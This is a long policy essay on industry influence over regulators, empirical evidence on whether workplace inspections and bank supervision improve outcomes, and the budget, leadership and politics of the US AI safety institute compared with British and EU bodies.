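Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but companies do so more effectively than the public. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. It found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no such pattern for other commenters.

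Much of the contact between industry and regulators happens before a rule is proposed and normally leaves no public record. Dodd-Frank was an exception because regulators chose to publish logs of their meetings. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) used those logs to study the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Financial firms, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93 percent of the roughly 450 contacts between July 2010 and October 2011, and JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings. Unions, advocacy groups, researchers and others accounted for the remaining 7 percent, or roughly 30 contacts.

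Regulators received about 8,000 letters before they drafted the rule, but 91 percent were versions of one form letter from a group of advocacy organizations. The other letters from private citizens averaged 86 words, and most were angry at the banks and offered no view on how to define the banned trading. The securities industry's letter was 19,500 words long and included legal arguments and data. Krawiec's figures show who tried to influence regulators, but she did not test whether any of them changed the rule.

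*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examines the effects of lobbying on 1,526 final rules that the White House budget office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied the office on only 126 of them. For those rules, the median difference between the agency's draft and the published version, measured by software, was 11 percent of the text. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with another 0.6 percentage points of change, and each additional meeting with only industry present with another 2.3 points. In one case, drug companies but no public interest groups lobbied over a rule on inhalers, and the final version gave an asthma drug an extra year on the market.

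The paper concludes that public interest groups do not seem to have the same influence as industry, but its figures are less clear. The estimate for a meeting attended only by public interest groups was about five points, larger than industry's but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence is stronger that industry lobbying is associated with changes to rules. Lobbying may not cause those changes, since companies may save their effort for rules that officials are already willing to alter.

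### When the volume itself is the advantage

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that a company can gain control of a rule by supplying more information than anyone else can process. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives and doesn't limit how much can be submitted. Small groups run out of time and money and drop out. The agency concedes some points to finish the rule by its deadline.

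Her example is an Environmental Protection Agency rule from the 1990s on toxic fumes from chemical storage tanks. Twenty-two companies and trade associations commented on the tanks, compared with two public interest groups and four states or state associations. The final rule, which also covered other equipment, ran to 223 pages and dealt with more than 100 disputed issues. If each issue took an employee a week to answer, the answers alone would take one person about two years.

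The rule required tight seals on most tanks but asked companies to check them only once a year, by eye, using their own staff. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two 30-day extensions. Monthly checks would have cost little, and the final rule did not explain why the agency had not required them. Wagner infers that nobody on the other side had time to contest the point. She can't prove that, and the agency may have had a reason it didn't record.

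To be able to sue over an issue, a company has to raise it in its comments, so its lawyers raise every issue they might sue over. Wagner does not assume that companies mean to overwhelm the agency. Environmental groups can add to the pressure by suing to enforce a deadline, which leaves the agency less time to study each objection. A 300-page comment is therefore poor evidence that an industry is trying to delay a rule, even when the rule is delayed as a result.

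Other groups and regulators themselves can also use the process. Research discussed by the Niskanen Center finds that agencies respond to coalitions of varied groups, and that officials use procedure to protect their own rules from interference.

### Britain: duties, targets and a dropped plan

British judges rarely strike down a regulator's rule because its cost estimates were weak, so industry puts pressure on regulators mainly through ministers and Parliament. Since 2017 many British regulators have had a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect economic growth. A 2023 law gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices banks, insurers and investment firms, a similar secondary objective. Staff have to spend some time showing that they considered growth, but a company that dislikes the decision has little chance of overturning it.

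In March 2025 the UK government promised to cut the administrative costs of regulation to business by a quarter before the next election. The target covers the hours that firms spend on forms and reports, whereas the American analysis requirements add to the hours that regulators spend. Meeting it could give regulators less to read, but they first have to review the existing requirements and decide which to drop. Inspectors also use some of the reports that firms find tedious to decide where to look.

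The FCA's best-known retreat that spring was from its plan to name more of the firms it was investigating. It normally named them only in exceptional circumstances, but in February 2024 it proposed to do so whenever it judged that to be in the public interest, arguing that this would deter misconduct and encourage witnesses to come forward. Trade associations objected that an announcement could ruin a firm that had done nothing wrong, since many investigations end without any action. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, publicly urged the regulator to reconsider.

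The FCA offered firms more notice and promised to weigh the harm to them, but a House of Lords committee still attacked the plan in its report *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*. In March 2025 the FCA dropped the new test but kept some narrower changes, such as confirming an investigation that a firm had already made public. Firms had campaigned against the plan, and they had a reasonable complaint about fairness. They won by persuading politicians and did not need to sue the FCA or overload it with paperwork.

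### Telling useful scrutiny from delay

The best argument for these procedures is that outsiders catch regulators' mistakes. By 2011 the same appeals court had already faulted the SEC's economic analysis in 2005 and 2010. ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported that Hester Peirce, later an SEC commissioner, and Jerry Ellig had found the agency's analysis before 2012 much worse than that of agencies under White House review. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favors less regulation, but Ellig (2016) also found, in *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable*, that the agency's analysis had improved.

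Geoffroy and Lee's results support the same conclusion. After the ruling, the SEC cited more academic research, including more papers on the costs of regulation, and its proposals drew fewer negative letters. When Geoffroy and Lee asked the cited academics how accurately the agency had described their work, 67 percent called the description mostly or completely accurate and 11 percent mostly or completely inaccurate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Evolving Role of Economic Analysis in SEC Rulemaking* (2015) reports that Commissioner Luis Aguilar drew on a paper by staff economists when he voted on a rule about who bears the risk of bundled loans.

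Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that lawyers greatly overrate how much strict procedures keep agencies accountable or prevent capture, and that the procedures do harm. But the harm may be smaller than critics suppose. In a 2010 study of rulemaking across the federal government, Yackee and Yackee found that procedural requirements generally did not stop agencies from acting, and in most cases did not stop them from acting in a reasonable time.

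More analysis is worth doing only if the losses it is expected to prevent exceed the cost of the delay, so a rule's small costs don't justify repeated study. Suppose a rule is expected to bring net benefits of $100 million a year. A study that delays it by six months costs the public $50 million. If the rule might contain a flaw that would cost $500 million over its lifetime, the study is worth doing when it has more than a one in ten chance of finding the flaw.

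A useful objection identifies an error that, if real, would change the decision. The Chamber's figures for the cost of a contested election and the complaint about inconsistent assumptions both did this. Objectors are also more credible when they share relevant data they hold instead of demanding that the agency find it. They also gain credibility by raising problems at the proposal stage, when they are easier to fix, and by supporting funding for the economists needed to do the analysis.

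Repeals offer another check on a group's motives, because they generally have to go through the same steps as new rules. Bloomberg Government reported in late 2025 that the SEC usually takes at least a year to adopt a rule after proposing it, and that its chairman, Paul Atkins, was looking for faster ways to give companies relief. A business group that insisted on exhaustive analysis of the shareholder voting rule should want the same for a rule that cuts its members' reporting. If it doesn't, its earlier concern was probably the outcome, not the quality of the analysis.

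## Studies of whether more regulatory staff and scrutiny change outcomes

Companies that want a smaller regulator usually say that staff cuts would do no harm, and the regulator's defenders disagree. Staffing figures alone can't settle this, because regulators send people where they expect trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016) that Federal Reserve supervisors spend two to three times as many hours on the companies they rate riskiest as on those they rate safest. A simple comparison of hours with risk would therefore link more supervision to more risk, even if supervision made banks safer.

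### Why inspected firms look worse

Suppose inspectors visit a group of factories after an unusually bad year, and their visits really do prevent one injury in ten.

| | Injuries per factory in the bad year | Injuries per factory in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Factories the inspectors visit | 12 | 7.2 |
| The same factories if nobody had visited | 12 | 8 |
| Other factories | 4 | 4 |

In the second year, the inspected factories have 80 percent more injuries than the others, which makes inspection look harmful. They have 40 percent fewer injuries than in their own bad year, but that comparison overstates the benefit of inspection. Most of the fall would have happened anyway, because a more ordinary year usually follows a very bad one. The true effect is a 10 percent reduction, which comes from comparing the first row with the second, but nobody can observe the second row in practice.

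The economist David Levine (2012) described both problems to a House subcommittee in testimony titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. He added that inspections also change how employers record injuries. In the late 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled, presumably because managers started writing injuries down.

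To estimate what would have happened under a different level of scrutiny, researchers look for cases where something unrelated to risk decided who was scrutinized. A lottery is best. Where there wasn't one, they have used a map from 1913, a calendar, and the distance to the nearest government office.

### Inspections by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspection targets at random from dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which employers have no new reason to report more fully after an inspection. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost fell by 26 percent. The true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent.

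Levine and his co-authors also looked for damage to the businesses and found none. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a fall of about 8 percent. The phrase "no detectable job loss" in the paper's title is accurate, but it does not mean that no jobs were lost.

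Levine estimated, based on the 26 percent fall in costs, that each inspection saved society roughly $230,000 over five years in medical costs and lost earnings. Using the 9.4 percent fall in injuries instead, the saving would be about $83,000, which is still large.

The study was also less random than it sounds. The researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn names, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, a review by the U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, rated the causal evidence "moderate", although the result suited the department.

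The same three researchers later studied inspections assigned by a true lottery, which existed because OSHA had too few inspectors. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA drew up yearly lists of the workplaces with the highest injury rates, about 3,500 on a primary list and 7,000 on a secondary one. Each local office told headquarters how many it could visit, and if it couldn't visit them all, software picked the targets at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010.

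The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering method afterwards. The first two rows below follow that plan and come from *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. The third row is the main result in the published paper. A serious injury here means one that keeps someone off work.

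| Estimate | Years covered | Fall in serious injuries | Injuries avoided per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of being picked by the lottery | 4 | 3% | |
| Effect of an actual visit | 4 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Effect of an actual visit, allowing for later visits to the comparison group | 5 | 9% | 2.4 |

If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a result as large as those in the first two rows about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. Within four years, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the workplaces the lottery picked, but also 28 percent of those it passed over, according to the appendix by Johnson and colleagues. The lottery therefore changed whether an inspector came at only about half of the workplaces, so its raw effect understates the effect of a visit. The third row's correction for this is reasonable but needs more assumptions, so the true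 effect probably lies between 4 and 9 percent.

Even the low figure implies that an inspection's benefits exceed its cost to OSHA. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the paper's estimate that each inspection yields about $125,000 in social benefit, roughly 35 times what it costs OSHA. The researchers value a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of one is worth some $43,000, against a cost of about $3,400 per inspection. Neither comparison includes what employers spend on fixing the hazards, though this trial, too, found no effect on sales, employment or business survival.

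*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) used the injury-rate cutoff for getting onto the list instead of the lottery. Workplaces just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, but far more likely to be inspected. Inspections reduced the rate of cases involving time off work, restricted duties or a job transfer in the following calendar year. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at about 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers. Li and Singleton found no effect in later years or on other kinds of case, and the benefit was less evident in health services than in manufacturing. The California study found that the improvement lasted at least five years, so the evidence on how long an inspection's effect lasts is mixed.

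Levine lists three studies, from 1979 and 1991, that found no link between inspections and injuries. None of them was randomized, so they deserve less weight than the lottery, but most of the older studies that found a benefit weren't randomized either. The research organization RAND examined a California rule that requires employers to run an injury prevention program. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that injuries fell 20 percent at workplaces that inspectors cited for breaking the rule's specific requirements. But RAND found no evidence that the state's workplace death rate had fallen after the rule took effect. One explanation RAND offers is that many employers never heard what the rule required.

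### Workplaces that inspectors never visit

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of about 8 million workplaces a year. Inspections would do far more good if the threat of one also kept other employers careful, and the federal program offers a way to test whether it does.

Workplaces just above the cutoff were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among the workplaces that weren't inspected, Johnson and his co-authors found no difference in later injuries between the two groups. This doesn't prove that threats are useless, because OSHA didn't tell a workplace it was on the list until an inspector arrived, so most managers had no particular reason to feel threatened.

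Companies seem to share lessons from inspections among their own sites. In an earlier report to the Labor Department, *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) found that an inspection at one site lowered the serious injury rate at the same company's other sites by 2.2 percent over four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same OSHA region. They did not detect an effect on other companies nearby. So when OSHA loses inspectors, most of the lost safety benefit is at the companies they would have inspected.

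The lottery data also give critics of OSHA a good argument, that it could have prevented more injuries with the same number of inspectors. The agency picked its targets by their injury rate two years earlier, which can reflect one unlucky year. If it had instead inspected the workplaces with the most injuries over several years, it would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries. Machine-learning predictions would have raised this only to 2.1 or 2.2 times. Simply using several years of injury data would therefore have done about as much good as nearly doubling the number of inspections, though OSHA could still be short of staff.

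OSHA has since changed how it chooses workplaces for its list. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the agency now uses three years of injury data, partly to find workplaces whose rates are rising. It still picks others based on a single year's rate.

### Bank supervisors' hours

Studies of bank supervision have used the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, which date from 1913. The regional Reserve Bank in each district supervises the bank holding companies, or firms that own banks, based there. In 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would rank near the top in St. Louis but far down the list in New York.

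Hirtle and her co-authors used confidential records of supervisors' time from 2006 to 2014 and found that the top companies in each district, roughly the five largest, got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. This is probably because managers at each Reserve Bank focus on their own biggest firms. The researchers then matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

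Bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending at the closely watched companies, and their earnings were steadier. According to the study, a 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours is associated with 9 to 10 percent lower earnings volatility, which protects a bank about as well as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The difference was greatest in downturns. The watched companies were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

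The researchers matched banks carefully, but a region's biggest bank may differ in ways they couldn't measure. For example, it may face less competition and so have less need to take risks. The researchers concede that this could explain some of the effect. Their method also excludes the very largest banks, which have no equivalents lower down another district's list, so the results provide little evidence about the firms whose failure would do the most damage.

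In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) asked what would happen if the Fed had more supervisors or assigned them differently. They warn that a study that ignores how supervisors choose which banks to focus on can wrongly find that supervision causes distress. To avoid this, they used the district ranking and two other incidental sources of variation in supervision: how much attention other banks in the district needed, and the examination calendar, which sends examiners to many smaller, healthy banks only every second year. All three gave consistent results.

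They estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank cuts its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the worst-rated banks, the reduction is 8 percentage points. Severe stress means either failure or a failing rating. Supervisors assign the ratings themselves, which could bias the result, but the effect on failure alone was similarly large.

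The Fed's supervisory staff grew by roughly half after the 2008 crisis. Eisenbach and his co-authors use a model to estimate that if the larger staff had been in place in 2007, bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and just after it. This suggests that the extra supervisors would have helped but would not have come close to preventing the crisis.

The Fed also shifted staff toward the biggest banks, and the share working on smaller ones fell by about half. Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so average risk across all banks rose. The Fed may still have made the right choice, because the failure of a giant bank does much more harm. But growth in a regulator's total staff can hide reduced oversight of part of the industry, just as growth in the drug agency's fee income can hide a squeeze on its other work.

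Five of the six people who wrote these two papers worked at the New York Fed, which supervises banks. They had access to time records that outsiders did not, but their employer would like supervision to matter. However, the paper on allocation also reported an unflattering finding, that supervisors give risky banks less attention than would minimize distress.

### Strict and lenient supervisors

How supervisors use their hours may matter more than how many they work. State-chartered banks provide a test because state and federal examiners alternate in examining them. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as state banks with less than $10 billion in assets, from 1996 to 2010, on a cycle of 12 or 18 months. Both sets of examiners therefore see the same bank in quick succession, in an order set by the calendar.

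The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The first version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) also reported that banks declared more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Agarwal and his co-authors attribute part of the gap between states to industry influence and part to the characteristics of the supervisory staff.

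The difference in ratings is very convincing because the rotation changes the examiners but not the bank. The link to failures is weaker, because lenient states may also have had worse economies or weaker banks. Strict examiners probably increased reported bad loans by making banks admit to existing ones, rather than by causing more loans to go bad in the few months before the next examination. Since both sets of examiners apply the same rules, the study is better evidence about incentives and skill than about the number of staff.

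The lower returns appear to be a cost. Hirtle and her co-authors cite several earlier studies of whether tough examiners discourage lending, and most found that tougher standards go with slower loan growth or stricter terms for borrowers. The banks' complaint deserves serious attention because small businesses are harmed when they can't get loans.

The closing of the Office of Thrift Supervision, the supervisor that Countrywide had chosen, points the other way. Other agencies took over supervision of its banks, which made up about 10 percent of all US depository institutions according to an earlier version of Granja and Leuz's *The Death of a Regulator*. In the later version, Granja and Leuz found that the new supervisors were stricter and that the banks then increased their small-business lending by roughly 10 percent on average.

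Most of the increase came from banks with plenty of capital, especially those that changed how they were managed after the handover. Granja and Leuz think the stricter examiners pushed these banks to correct poor lending practices. But the handover came as the country was recovering from a housing crash that had hit this kind of lender hard, so some of the growth might have been recovery that the comparison banks had already had.

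The two sets of findings are compatible. A bank with little capital can't lend much once it has to admit its losses, while a sound bank with a badly run loan department can lend more once supervisors make it fix the department. If this explanation is right, strict supervision reduces lending most when many banks are weak, just after a crisis, which is also when legislators are most likely to demand it.

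### Distance from the regulator

The studies of the SEC rely on geography. Kedia and Rajgopal, in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that the agency is more likely to investigate companies near its offices, which is consistent with it having too few staff to travel. Nearby companies were also less likely to restate their accounts, that is, to correct figures they had already reported.

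Companies near SEC offices restated their accounts less often. This is good evidence that they kept better books, because if closer scrutiny had only exposed more errors, they would have restated more often. But these companies are also in big financial centers, where better auditors and more inquisitive investors may have improved their bookkeeping.

Office closures avoid part of that problem, because the companies stay put while the regulator moves away. The 2017 version of *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* finds that after the SEC closed its Houston and Seattle offices, illegal insider trading at nearby companies rose significantly compared with similar companies elsewhere. The study counts cases that the SEC pursued, and the agency should catch fewer violations after moving away, so the true increase was probably larger. However, two cities are a small sample. For banks, Hirtle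 and her co-authors cite two studies of supervisors' office closures that found more risk and lower profits afterwards.

Official records may also miss much of the scrutiny of companies. Gerken, Irlbeck and colleagues, in *Watching the Watchdogs*, used smartphone location data to trace visits between SEC offices and corporate headquarters. Many took place outside formal investigations. A study that measures scrutiny by counting investigations will therefore understate it, and an agency could lose much of this informal contact without any change in its published statistics.

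Of these cases, the closures most resemble the recent American staff cuts, but the cuts will be much harder to study. Houston lost its office while other cities kept theirs, but in 2025 the SEC lost staff across the whole agency. Its priorities also changed that year, so either could explain a change in company behavior. Misconduct is usually measured by the number of cases the agency brings, which would fall after a staff cut even if misconduct rose. A researcher could compare regional offices that lost many people with those that lost few, provided that people's reasons for leaving had nothing to do with the companies they oversaw.

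### Rare disasters, specialist reviewers and AI models

These studies can detect effects because injuries and bad loans are common. Nuclear accidents are rare, and so are failures of giant banks, which is partly why Hirtle and her co-authors used bad loans and volatile earnings. If 90 reactors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and a staff cut doubled that risk, the expected number of accidents in a decade would rise from 0.9 to 1.8, and the chance of having none would fall from 41 percent to 17 percent. A decade with no accidents, or with one, would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the cut was safe.

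Fewer small accidents do not necessarily mean fewer disasters. Inspections that prevented cuts and falls may have done nothing about explosions, and RAND's figures show that injuries can fall at cited workplaces without a visible change in deaths. Reactor owners could point to excellent safety indicators in the years before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse.

The studies are more useful for deciding whether to hire another inspector than for deciding whether to hire another specialist. OSHA chose workplaces by lottery from a list that its local offices couldn't finish, so an extra inspector would have visited more workplaces on the same list, with about the same effect at each one. On the estimates above, 50 more inspections would cost OSHA $170,000 and prevent between 40 and 120 serious injuries over the next four or five years.

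A toxicologist's work on a drug review differs from one drug to the next. The FDA staffing study measured the speed of reviews but not their quality. Studies of supervisors' hours count a novice's hour the same as an expert's. Hirtle and her co-authors say they can't observe the quality of supervision, although research on state and federal examiners suggests that quality matters.

AI safety institutes lack most of what made these studies possible. OSHA had more than 10,000 workplaces on its lists each year, the right to enter them, and an injury count for each one. An institute tests models from a few developers, mostly with their agreement, and has no accepted measure of harm for comparing the models. Its findings also don't lead to fines. The 9 percent fall in injuries therefore can't be used to estimate what an institute's testing achieves.

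The closest parallel to an AI safety institute's work is probably bank supervisors' questioning of banks. Hirtle and her co-authors suggest that requests for data may push banks to build better risk-tracking systems, and that supervisors who see many banks may carry good practice from one to another. An institute that tests several companies' models could do the same. But the study measured only the total effect of supervisors' attention, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the questions and how much from the power to punish banks that ignored them.

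## AI safety institutes: disputes so far and the arguments to expect

The American AI safety institute has had three names, but its budget has barely changed. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards, and it has no power to regulate companies. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 but passed no law to establish it, so a later administration could redirect or close it without legislation, as the EPA's leaders did with IRIS. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute's staff test major new models before release.

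In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. The center kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to resist foreign regulation that he thought would burden American companies.

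### Money and legal status

Politicians have proposed very different sums for the center.

| Proposal | Amount per year | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Administration's request, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Congress has not decided |
| House committee bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Approved in committee in June |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million | Withdrawn |

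According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million through the center. Because the $10 million is a ceiling, NIST could spend much less on the center and still follow its instructions. For FDA drug review, by contrast, the law sets a minimum.

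The administration took "safety" out of the center's name, but it has also asked to increase the center's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts current funding at $11 million and the request at $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or 14 percent. NIST planned to use the center's increase to speed up American AI and its adoption abroad, to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and to analyze leading Chinese models.

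In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the center into law. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill. Even the $100 million would only have been an authorization, and appropriators would still have had to vote the money every year.

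The committee also left open what kind of body the center should be. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to make the center a separate agency within the Commerce Department, what further authority it should have and how much money it needs.

Senate appropriators published their fiscal 2027 proposals on November 12, after a long delay (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms, as a way to make the country more competitive. The committee's summary of the bill lists $1.1 billion for NIST, compared with the $854 million the administration requested, and does not mention the center. The stopgap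 law now funding the government expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, so the center does not yet know its budget for the fiscal year that began in October.

### Directors, reports and the White House

The center's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months.

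Nobody gave a reason for Fall's departure (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

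Meanwhile, other officials made the most important decisions about AI models. In June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. Lutnick lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after saying he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Sizov notes that CAISI was not at the center of that dispute. CAISI was also not listed among the federal bodies taking part in Gold Eagle, a White House program set up in July to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities.

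The center has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. But the framework is voluntary, and officials had still not published it a month after finalizing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

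In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. By November, former officials told the Associated Press, the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center had by then become CAISSI because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

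People disagree about whether the move will harm the center. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others argued that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. They may be right about the money, since officials are more likely to pay for advice they use. But if the center's findings stay secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have softened them.

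### Who caused the setbacks

The public record doesn't show an industry campaign behind any of these setbacks. No testimony, lawsuit or lobbying record has emerged in which a company asked for any of these changes. A cabinet secretary changed the name and aims, the administration removed the director, and officials moved the reporting lines. Nobody has explained why the reports stopped. Congress set the budget, and the committee members who discussed raising it in June gave their own reasons for waiting.

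If the reported reason for Burns's removal is correct, Anthropic's enemies in government caused it. The company's competitors might have welcomed it, but that doesn't show they were involved.

But the line between industry and government is less clear than usual here. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser until March 2026, is a venture capitalist, and an official who shares an industry's views can act on them without being lobbied. The evidence therefore can't rule out industry influence, especially in private conversations.

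### Britain and the European Union

The closest foreign counterparts have more staff, and one of them has real power over companies.

| | American center | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Parent body | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Size | About $10 million a year | About eight times the American budget, with over 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
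| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
| Power to restrict a model | No | No | Yes |

Britain also renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers presented this narrower scope as a way to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute's budget remained large, and it still publishes results on named companies' models.

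The British institute also works without a statute of its own. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. As in the United States, the reported pressure came mainly from another government, although companies also benefited from the delay.

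The EU AI Office is a full regulator for the largest models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million.

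Companies have fought this office much more openly than they have fought the two voluntary institutes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the act's main obligations for two years. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply with those rules, arguing that it went far beyond the act. Laboratories made the same argument about remit against the FDA. A company can make it in good faith, because a code that adds duties the legislature never wrote is a real problem. The American government also lobbied against the code.

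In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay other parts of the act, on AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The same proposal would have widened the AI Office's scope by putting it in charge of more products, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

One reason for the difference is that the European office can cost a company hundreds of millions of euros, while an American or British tester can only damage its reputation.

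### What companies have asked for

Most of the leading American developers have asked for a stronger federal institute. In 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging Congress to make the American institute permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, later led another letter asking for more money for NIST, and the two dozen signers again included AI companies. ABC News reports that OpenAI has since asked policymakers for more money and support for the center.

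In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI also suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government, possibly run by a remodeled AI Safety Institute. In return, participating companies would get relief from state AI laws. That August, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

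Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 to preserve the institute. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require model evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

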